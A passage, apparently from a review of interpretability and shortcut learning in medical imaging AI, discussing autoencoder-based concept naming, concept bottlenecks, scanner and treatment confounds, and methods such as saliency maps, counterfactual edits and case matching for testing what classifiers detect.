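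Gorton describes the work as a very early report that relies on examples and doesn't systematically defend the general claim. The drawings and the photographs from ten activation ranges are good evidence that the new directions respond to curves. They don't show how many curves in ordinary photographs the directions miss, or what the network would lose if the directions were removed.

### Naming directions in medical models

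A sparse autoencoder produces too many directions for doctors to inspect, so researchers have used AI models to name them. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) studied MedCLIP, which matches chest X-rays with reports. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) studied two image encoders, BiomedParse and DINOv3, on slices from CT and MRI scans.

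| Study | Named by | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedGemma, from 30 X-rays | MedGemma, on 60 X-rays | 21 different names with about 70% accuracy or more (guessing = 50%) |
| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o, from 50 text samples | A language model, on up to 200 other text samples | 288 of 16,384 directions with an F1-score above 0.75 |
| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma, from five images and their metadata | A separate run of MedGemma, on the same images | Correct name ranked first of five for 83 of 100 DINOv3 directions and 70 of 100 BiomedParse directions (guessing = 20) |

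MedGemma is an image-and-text model for medicine. In all three studies, AI models produce the scores, and Renzulli et al. and Wesp et al. both say that experts still need to evaluate the names. A model that mistakes a breathing tube for a sign of disease can make the same mistake both when it names a direction and when it checks the name.

In MedCLIP, the best name was for severe fluid in the lung tissue with trapped air, at 82%. Only two of MedCLIP's original units had names that reached 70%, compared with about ten times as many autoencoder directions. But there were only 512 original units, while the autoencoder had 8,192 directions, about 5,700 of which were ever active. If Renzulli and colleagues checked them all, about 0.4% of the original units and 0.4% of the active directions had good names. With 60 images per check, about eight of the 5,700 directions would reach 70% by guessing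 alone. Luck can't easily explain the few names at 75% or above, and names shuffled between directions did worse overall. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some directions have meaningful names, but weak evidence that the autoencoder made a larger share of units interpretable.

Wesp and colleagues' scores are higher partly because the task was easier. They tested the 100 directions with the most consistent anatomy and used the names of other directions as the wrong answers, so a question could involve telling an abdominal CT scan from a brain MRI scan, which is easy. They also checked each name on the images used to produce it, so they didn't test whether it fits new images. Their collection excludes diseased patients, so the results cover anatomy, scan type and similar properties, but not disease detection.

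Their experiment included a useful control, a version of BiomedParse with random weights. An autoencoder could often reconstruct its activations about as well as those of the trained models, explaining 59% to 92% of their variation. But classifiers that used the resulting directions to recognise anatomy had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for classifiers that used the trained models' full activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful directions.

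### Names that come from reports

Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted its ability to read chest X-rays. Each sample came from the material MAIRA-2 processes, which includes the radiologist's report. A direction named "detection of pleural effusions" could therefore respond to fluid in the image, to the word in the text, or to both. Some of the best-scoring names clearly described writing, such as the use of "however" to introduce a possible problem.

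About 46% of the directions had an F1-score below 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance level. The threshold should probably be higher, because on a balanced test, a judge who says that every sample matches the name gets an F1-score of 0.67. The judge in this study tended to find the samples that activated a direction but also included many that didn't, which suggests that the names were often too general.

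Names based on reports can also reflect correlations in those reports. Patients with severe fluid in the lungs often have breathing tubes, and their reports are likely to describe the fluid. Suppose a direction responds to the tube, and 18 of its 20 most activating X-rays have reports that mention fluid, while only 8 have reports that mention the tube. A language model that reads the reports will probably name the direction "fluid". That name will score well against more reports from the same hospital, because fluid and tubes occur together there too. To catch the error, the experimenter needs X-rays that show fluid without a tube and others that show a tube without fluid, labeled by someone who has looked at the images.

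*CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) relied even more heavily on reports. Tang and colleagues trained 100 models, similar to sparse autoencoders, to predict a chest X-ray classifier's internal activations from the image and its report together. What a radiologist wrote can therefore activate a pattern in these models, and a new X-ray has no report until someone has read the image. The classifier's training labels also came from the reports. Tang and colleagues selected about 5,000 patterns, partly by how similar the reports were for the images that activated each pattern most. They had not yet named the patterns or asked radiologists to check the explanations, but they planned to do both.

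Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether MAIRA-2 uses its directions. They added a direction to the model's activations, a method called steering, and compared the reports before and after. Another language model judged whether the intended content had changed and whether anything else had. Even with the most successful direction, just 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. With the direction named after pleural effusion, 27.4% showed both intended and unintended changes. In one example, the new report added a small effusion but also possible collapsed lung tissue, which often accompanies an effusion.

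That example has at least two possible explanations. The direction may combine the two findings, which the sparsity penalty can encourage, or it may represent only effusion, with later layers adding the finding that usually goes with it in reports. We can't tell which is right by steering, because steering changes the activation directly and doesn't show which images produce that activation.

### Concept bottlenecks

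A concept bottleneck model converts an image into a score for each named concept, and its final classifier bases its answer only on those scores. A person can read the scores, overwrite one and see whether the answer changes.

*Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) added such a bottleneck to existing medical networks, with 34 concepts for ultrasound images of the ovaries and 10 for chest X-rays. When the model gave a wrong answer, a program ranked the concepts by their influence on the correct class's score. It then overwrote the most influential ones with 0 or 1, looking for the smallest set that would correct the answer. The researchers retrained the final classifier on the corrected examples while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Accuracy on chest X-rays rose from 57% to 59%. On ultrasound images, it stayed at 85% in one test set and rose from 74.0% to 75.3% in the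 other.

Thapa and colleagues say that these interventions separate causal concepts from spurious ones. They do show which scores the final classifier depends on. But because that classifier is linear, the effect of overwriting a score follows directly from its weight:

change in class score = weight × (new concept score − old concept score)

Suppose the score for fluid around the lung has a weight of 3 in the disease score, and the model gives an X-ray a fluid score of 0.1. Changing the fluid score to 1 raises the disease score by 2.7. The result would be the same if the model had based its fluid score on the scanner, the patient's position or random noise, since the final classifier never receives the image. The experiment therefore shows how the classifier responds to a high fluid score, but not whether the model detected fluid in the X-ray.

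To test that, an experimenter has to change the image rather than the concept scores. Adding fluid to an X-ray should raise the fluid score, while a placebo edit should not. Comparing the scores with expert labels also helps, as long as the labels come from the images. Thapa and colleagues took the concept labels for the chest X-rays from the text of the reports, and also checked the model's predictions against the reports. Retraining the final classifier can reduce the weight it gives to a misleading concept, but a fluid score that actually measures the scanner will still do so afterwards.

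## How a medical classifier can score well without detecting the disease

A score for fluid around the lung can agree with most of the labels even if it measures which scanner took the image. Hospitals differ in how common a disease is among their patients and in how they make images. A hospital with an intensive care unit X-rays more very ill people than an outpatient clinic does, and it may well use different machines. Any trace of the machine in the image then helps to predict the label. This trace is a confound, and it becomes a shortcut if a trained model relies on it.

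### Reading only the scanner

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 images, 40% of them from people with the disease, and hospital B supplies 1,000 images, 5% of them from people with the disease. A classifier recognises hospital A's scanner perfectly, ignores everything else, and calls every image from hospital A diseased:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (answer: "diseased") | 400 | 600 |
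| Hospital B (answer: "healthy") | 50 | 950 |
| Total | 450 | 1,550 |

The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is 400/450, or 0.889. The specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, is 950/1,550, or 0.613. Because the classifier gives only two answers, its AUC is the average of these figures, 0.75. Within each hospital, however, its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, because it gives every patient there the same answer. Someone who saw only the overall AUC might mistake the classifier for a promising first attempt.

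The AUC here covers 450 × 1,550, or 697,500 pairs of images:

| Diseased image | Healthy image | Pairs | Classifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 380,000 | Always right |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 30,000 | Always wrong |
| Same hospital as the healthy image | Same hospital as the diseased image | 287,500 | Tie, which counts as half |

The AUC is therefore (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or 0.75. More than half of the pairs consist of a diseased patient at hospital A and a healthy person at hospital B, whom no doctor at either hospital has to compare.

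If the hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and p and q are the shares of diseased images at A and B, the scanner alone gives

AUC = 0.5 + (p − q) / (2(p + q)(2 − p − q))

The AUC is 0.5 when the disease is equally common at both hospitals. It falls only slightly, to 0.70, when the disease is rarer, with prevalences of 4% and 0.5% instead of 40% and 5%.

The scanner can also make a weak detector look like a good one. Suppose another classifier has an AUC of 0.70 within each hospital but gives every image from hospital A a higher score than any image from hospital B. Its AUC on the pooled images is (380,000 + 0.7 × 287,500) / 697,500, or 0.83.

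### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept 3,807 images from Indiana for an outside test. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

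The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. A rule that ranked the pooled images by hospital, without using the X-rays, had an AUC of 0.861.

The mix of pairs explains the high pooled score. Judging from the study's accuracy figures, about 74% of the pairs compared a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia to an NIH X-ray without it. A network would have a pooled AUC of 0.93 if it ranked all of those pairs correctly, ranked all the opposite pairs wrongly, and did only as well as this one within each hospital. This network did no better within Mount Sinai than in Indiana, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that it was worse at recognising pneumonia there.

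Ranking Mount Sinai patients higher could still have been reasonable if they looked sicker. Many were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling also differed, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, but the split between the hospitals varied:

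| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on new images from the same two hospitals. The networks must have learned which hospital had more pneumonia, because the AUC also rose when the NIH had most of it. A fixed tendency to give Mount Sinai patients higher scores can't explain that rise. The apparent decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images had pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the first and third rows overlap (0.552 to 0.730, and 0.645 to 0.819).

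A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side helped, but they weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

Using X-rays from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department without a single error. The researchers later discovered that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

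### Where confounds come from

Medical confounds can be sorted by how they get into the picture:

| Origin | Examples | Why it can predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Contrast, sharpness, the field strength of an MRI scanner, the stain and colour of a tissue slide | Different machines and laboratories serve different patients |
| Annotation | Left and right markers, rulers, ink on the skin | Staff mark some patients or lesions more often than others |
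| Position and projection | Lying or standing, X-rays passing from front to back or back to front | Very ill patients often can't stand at a fixed machine |
| Treatment | Chest drains, breathing tubes | Doctors treat people they have already diagnosed |
| Patient characteristics | Age, sex, body mass | Some groups have the disease more often |

The categories overlap in practice. For example, a portable X-ray machine changes the contrast, projection and kind of patient in the picture at once.

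Differences in contrast and sharpness that come from how an image was acquired are particularly hard to remove, because the signs of disease also consist of contrast and fine detail. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues devised a way to look for these differences in a dataset before anyone trains a disease classifier on it. They took 46,894 chest X-rays with no labelled finding, split them at random, and changed the contrast or the sharpness of one half. Then they trained networks to tell the halves apart. With no labelled disease in either half, the networks had to learn the alteration.

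Zhang and colleagues then ran these networks on collections of chest X-rays from people with and without COVID-19. An AUC far from 0.5 means that contrast or sharpness predicts the diagnosis. On COVIDx, a public collection, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections curated by medical professionals, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues describe these three as free of such shortcuts, although some of the values differed slightly from 0.5, and by their own rule any significant difference counts as a shortcut.

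A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on test images from COVIDx, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. Another classifier was trained on images from Henry Ford Health, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. It had an AUC of 0.78 on test images from the same source and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other collections. The comparison shows that COVIDx contained a shortcut and that a classifier trained on it failed on other data. Contrast and sharpness may not have caused the failure, since COVIDx may differ from the other collections in many other ways.

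Doctors often draw on the skin near a lesion they plan to remove, so ink may be more common in pictures of melanoma. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe, using three sets of images with 130 lesions each. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly increased false alarms on harmless moles.

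An annotation can also be associated with benign lesions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied a public collection in which coloured calibration patches appear beside 46% of the 19,298 benign lesions and none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A rule that called every lesion without a patch malignant would therefore find all the cancers and have an AUC of 0.73, without using the skin. The classifier they trained relied partly on the patches. It missed significantly more cancers when they pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions.

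The projection of a chest X-ray, meaning the direction in which the beam passes through the body, is a clue to how ill the patient is. Staff usually take portable X-rays from the front, with the patient in bed, and fixed-machine X-rays from behind, with the patient standing. The projection may also be printed on the image. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to recognise the projection. A network trained on unaltered X-rays became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the printed text, so it had learned to rely partly on the text rather than the anatomy. Networks trained without the text did well whether or not it was present.

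Anyone balancing a dataset by projection can't safely rely on the projection recorded in the image files. The field that Selby and colleagues checked gave a projection for only 56.5% of images, and in 2.9% of those it would have led them to treat a side view as a frontal one.

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show a drain, and warn that a network may learn to detect the obvious tube instead of the subtler air. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied this problem in 2020.

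Suppose a drain is visible in 60 of 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax and in 9 of 900 X-rays without a pneumothorax. A network that detects only drains has a hit rate of 0.60, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.795. About 87% of its alarms are correct. Yet it misses all 40 patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain, and these patients most need the condition to be detected.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, examined how much a fracture classifier depended on information about the patient and the hospital. They ran hip X-rays from Mount Sinai through a network trained on everyday photographs, summarised its activations on each image in ten numbers, and fitted a simple classifier to those numbers. It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Without the image, five facts about the patient,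 such as age and whether they had recently fallen, gave an AUC of 0.79, and facts about hospital procedure, such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority, gave 0.89.

The researchers then kept all 207 test images with fractures but changed the images they compared them with. For each fracture, they picked the most similar case without one, using a longer list of characteristics each time:

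| Test images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection, as many as there were fractures | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the classifier did no better than guessing (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the patient and hospital variables were the main source of its predictions. Matching only on age and sex, as some studies do, would have revealed almost none of this. But the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 can't be attributed to patient differences alone, because matching patients' symptoms also evened out how often the fractures came from each of the two main scanners.

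The design may have encouraged the classifier to use the hospital variables. Its ten numbers captured the directions in which the images varied most, and the scanner was the largest source of variation. A thin fracture line could easily have been lost in an image shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. The 17,587 training images also included only 572 fractures.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model from the University of Adelaide, which had an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched images. That model was trained on about twice as many images, and it first located the hip joint and then examined the joint at much higher resolution. The test was less strict because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match, but an AUC of 0.99 on matched images suggests that the model relied very little on the variables they did match.

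### Encoding, losing accuracy and relying

Papers on scanners and hospitals often run three findings together:

| Finding | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the scanner | A probe can name the scanner from the model's activations | Whether the disease score depends on that information |
| The model loses accuracy on a new scanner | The model scores lower on images from a scanner it wasn't trained on | Why it scores lower |
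| The model relies on the scanner | The disease score changes when the scanner's trace changes and the patient stays the same | Whether the model also detects the disease |

Encoding is the weakest finding. In Badgeley and colleagues' study, image features from a network that had never been trained on X-rays identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. The network encoded the scanner because scanners change how an image looks, much as Rane and colleagues' skin-lesion network encoded the artificial mark. Zech and colleagues provide weaker evidence of encoding, because they trained a network specifically to identify the hospital. Its success shows that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network kept it.

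A model can lose accuracy on a new scanner even if it never used the scanner as a shortcut. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue, which makes cancers harder to see. All the women had healthy breasts, and a commercial program supplied the density labels. A network trained only on images from Hologic machines had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on General Electric images. A network trained only on General Electric images had an AUC of 0.97 on General Electric images, and 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two manufacturers.

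Luck in training can't explain these gaps, because five more Hologic networks, trained on separate groups of women, all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images. The network also can't have learned to use the manufacturer as a shortcut, because all its training images came from Hologic machines, whether or not the breasts were dense. Presumably, the network learned what density looks like in Hologic images, and General Electric's different detectors or processing changed that appearance. Hickman and colleagues could not tell whether the detectors or the processing was responsible. Their images date from 2012 to 2015, so the exact figures may not hold for current machines.

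A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret when the training data come from several scanners. Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, tested ten large networks that other groups had trained on microscope slides of tissue. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on the networks' activations. One task was to sort small squares of breast tissue into four types, using 583 slides from five medical centres and seven scanners. They first trained and tested on slides from all the scanners, then left each scanner out of training in turn and tested on its slides.

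Leaving the test scanner out of the training data lowered the average F1-score by 13.6 to 19.5 percentage points, depending on the network, and accuracy by 5.6 to 10.9 points. A classifier based on a network called Phikon-v2 mistook 3.9% of non-invasive tissue for invasive cancer when the scanners were mixed, and 30.4% on unfamiliar scanners. For Virchow2, the most robust network, this error rate rose from 2.8% to 14.1%. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points on an easier task, telling tumours from benign tissue in bowel slides.

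The F1-scores probably exaggerate the effect of the scanner. One of the seven scanners had no squares of invasive tissue, and the spread of the results suggests that its F1-score for invasive tissue was counted as zero. Without that zero, Virchow2's average for invasive tissue would rise from 0.656 to about 0.765, close to the 0.784 it reached when the researchers left out a whole medical centre instead. Three of the centres had only one scanner each, so leaving out one of those scanners also left out the centre and its way of staining tissue. Akebli and Della Mea acknowledge that the effects of scanner and centre can't be fully separated without repeated scans of the same tissue.

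Their results have two possible explanations. The new scanners may have changed how the tissue looked, as in the mammography study. The scanner also predicted the label, as in the two-hospital example, so the classifier may have relied on that instead. Of the non-invasive and invasive squares, 82% of those from one scanner were non-invasive, compared with 17% of those from another. Learning this difference could have raised a classifier's score on the mixed images, but it wouldn't have helped with a scanner absent from the training data. Akebli and Della Mea also found that Phikon-v2's activations clustered by scanner more clearly than Virchow2's did. This shows that Phikon-v2 encoded information about the scanner that the classifier could have used, but it doesn't show that the classifier used it.

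A model can also rely on a shortcut without losing accuracy at a new hospital. Suppose a third hospital uses hospital A's scanner in intensive care and hospital B's scanner for outpatients, with the same rates of disease as before. The classifier that reads only the scanner will again have an AUC of 0.75. Chest drains are a more likely example of such a shortcut, since doctors everywhere use them to treat the same condition. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little use to doctors.

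## Separating a clinical finding from a scanner or hospital signal

A network that detects chest drains instead of the clinical finding can do well at any hospital that uses them, so good results at a new hospital don't show which of the two it detects. An experimenter can learn more by changing the confound, holding it constant, or scanning the same tissue on different machines. A study from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic shows what testing at other hospitals can and can't establish.

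### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that many of these networks had been trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. They trained their own network the same way to find out what it would learn.

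They put together two datasets from four public collections and excluded side views and X-rays of patients lying down:

| | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center |
| Dataset II | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia |

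Networks trained on Dataset I did well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance is measured as the AUC above 0.5, the score for guessing, then a drop from 1.00 to 0.75 would be a loss of half. DeGrave and colleagues had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts because its images came from one region and one research team. But networks trained on Dataset II also did well on its test images and poorly on Dataset I. The positive and negative images in Dataset II still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

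The researchers tested two other explanations for the gap. Large networks may be especially prone to learning confounds, but the gap was no smaller with a smaller network or a simple classifier based on fixed image features. The datasets also defined COVID-19 differently. Images chosen for publication probably show visible signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

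The drop in performance suggested a shortcut but did not identify one, because the signs of COVID-19 might also have looked different in the new images. Similarly, the mammography networks in Hickman and colleagues' study lost accuracy on other manufacturers' machines even though their training images contained no manufacturer shortcut.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel by its importance to a classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which compares an X-ray x with reference X-rays x′, here from training patients without COVID-19. It blends the two in varying proportions and measures how the score f responds to each pixel i:

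importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

The average covers many references and values of α between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the score always rises by 5 for each unit of a pixel's brightness. If the pixel's brightness is 0.9 in the X-ray and averages 0.1 in the references, its importance is 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4. The importances of all the pixels add up to the difference between the X-ray's score and the references' average score.

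The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the COVID-19 images from publications and websites. Other important regions included the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

A saliency map shows which pixels affect the score, but not which property of those pixels matters. If it highlights the lungs, the network could be responding to the hazy patches of COVID-19 pneumonia or to the contrast of one hospital's machines, which affects the whole image. A map that highlights a marker outside the lungs can therefore raise suspicion of a shortcut, but a map concentrated on the lungs can't rule one out.

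The map also depends on the method that produced it. A method that mostly traces the outlines in a picture will produce a convincing map whatever the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it isn't evidence of what the network learned. The choice of references could matter too, but DeGrave and colleagues got similar maps when they took the references from the other dataset. Viewers can also misread an informative map, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment with captioned photographs.

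### Generated counterfactuals

Each saliency map covers a single image. To look for systematic differences between positive and negative X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues used CycleGAN to train two image generators. One redraws a negative X-ray to look like a positive one, and the other does the reverse. Each generator trains against a network trained to distinguish its output from real images. Training also penalises the generators if passing an image through both doesn't return the original, which discourages needless changes.

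The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, so the datasets contained real signs of COVID-19. The generators also often added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn X-rays the opposite label.

The classifiers must therefore have relied on something that the generators changed. But the generators changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The generators had also learned from the X-rays without using the classifiers' scores, so they would have made the same changes even if the classifiers had ignored the markers.

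Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black-box model with another, which makes it hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's. Their alternative uses no generator:

1. Take an image that the classifier calls healthy, and find the most similar image that it calls diseased.
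2. Identify a minimal set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough for that answer.
3. Choose a small region of the healthy image and move its pixel values towards those in the set, a little at a time, until the classifier's answer changes.
4. If the answer doesn't change, try a larger region.

Every change then comes from pixels that affected this classifier's answers. The result doesn't have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this useful because a small, medically meaningless change that produces a diagnosis exposes a fault in the classifier. The method finds one change that is enough to alter the answer, but it doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on that change.

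### Swapped markers and shifted shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues tested two suspected shortcuts by editing X-rays. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and they moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images. They measured the effects in log odds, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted probability p:

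| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image's marker added to the negative image | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative image's marker added to the positive image | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

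A rise of 13.85 would increase a predicted probability from 0.005% to about 98%. The last column follows from the study's p-values, which equal (r + 1)/1,001, where r is how many of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

The random patches controlled for the effect of cutting and pasting itself. They were the same size as the marker or shoulder region, and in the shoulder test they went into the same corners. That so few of them had a comparable effect is strong evidence that the networks relied on the markers and on the position of the shoulders in these X-rays. The saliency map supports the shoulder result, since it highlighted the shoulders after they were moved but not before.

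The reported changes come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a different marker would change the diagnosis across patients. A random patch seldom contains a bright letter with sharp edges, so it is an imperfect control. Swapping markers between two negative X-rays would be a better control, because it would add an unfamiliar letter that isn't typical of the positive images.

### When both hospitals share the confound

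An external test can expose a network that relies on arrows found in only one dataset, because the new images lack them. A network that relies on a confound can still pass if the confound predicts the disease equally well in both datasets, which is how the scanner-only classifier could keep its AUC of 0.75 at a third hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues found confounds that could also help a classifier on external images. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex or the projection of an X-ray also did well on those images. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, for instance, a classifier could use the patient's sex to predict the disease at both. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in both datasets, and the shoulder test had already shown that the classifier used it.

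They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance had disappeared on external data, and shared confounds could explain some of the rest. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from confounds. Recognising sex in an external image shows that the information is available, but not that the COVID-19 classifier uses it. Some of the lost half may also have come from real signs of disease that looked different in the new images.

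Testing on data from an external hospital is most informative when the confound is not correlated with the disease there. For example, testing on data from a hospital that X-rays every patient in the same position would show how well a classifier does when it can't use projection as a cue.

### Scoring within one scanner or treatment group

An experimenter who suspects that a network is detecting the scanner instead of the clinical finding can calculate the AUC separately for each scanner. Each AUC then compares only images from the same scanner, so differences between scanners can't explain a high value. The scanner-only classifier would have failed this test, since its AUC within each hospital was 0.5.

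A good AUC within each scanner shows that the classifier also uses something else, but not that it ignores the scanner. Suppose the scores of healthy patients average 0 and those of diseased patients average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal distribution. Suppose also that images from scanner A get an extra 2 points, and that the classifier reports disease when the score exceeds 2:

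| | AUC | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.92 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Scanner B | 0.92 | 50.0% | 2.3% |

Adding the same amount to every score from one scanner doesn't change the ranking of its patients, so the AUC for that scanner stays the same. But if two scanners share a threshold, the network could give false alarms for half the healthy patients on scanner A and miss half the diseased patients on scanner B. The hit rate and false-alarm rate at the working threshold are therefore worth reporting for each scanner. A difference in these rates doesn't prove that the network relies on the scanner, since one hospital may have more patients with advanced, obvious disease.

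The same approach works for treatment. Scoring a pneumothorax classifier only on patients without a chest drain shows whether it can detect the condition before treatment. These groups are often small. With 40 untreated patients and a hit rate of 70%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 60% or 80%.

Dividing the images by scanner doesn't remove confounds within each scanner's images. One machine may serve both an emergency department and a ward with sicker patients, and the two may position patients differently or use different markers.

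### Matching cases and controls

Splitting the images into separate groups becomes impractical when there are several confounds. Four scanners, two projections, two sexes and five age bands make 80 groups, so 200 diseased images would leave an average of 2.5 in each. Matching avoids this by pairing each diseased patient with a similar patient without the disease. If the classifier still ranks diseased patients higher, the matched variables can't explain its success. Badgeley and colleagues' hip-fracture classifier failed this test, with an AUC of 0.52 after they matched on all the patient and hospital variables.

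The test controls only for variables that hospitals record, and only as precisely as patients are matched on them. Images from the same scanner model can still differ in exposure settings, and when ages are matched to within ten years, the diseased group can still be a few years older. Diseased patients without a good match are also excluded, and they may be the most unusual or the most severely ill.

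A fall in AUC after matching doesn't always mean that the classifier relied on a confound. Suppose breathless patients usually get a portable X-ray. Matching on portable X-ray use would then compare pneumonia patients with other breathless patients, many of whom have heart failure or another lung disease that looks similar. The groups would be harder to tell apart even from the lungs alone. To help separate the two explanations, radiologists could read the matched and unmatched images without patient details. If their AUC fell as much as the classifier's, the harder comparison could explain the result.

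### Hiding the diseased region

If a classifier still predicts pneumonia with the lungs blacked out, the prediction must come from something else in the image. An experimenter can test what an existing classifier uses by showing it covered images, or test whether the dataset contains predictive information outside the lungs by training a new classifier on covered images. If the classifier hasn't been retrained, the test also needs a placebo mask, as with any other edit.

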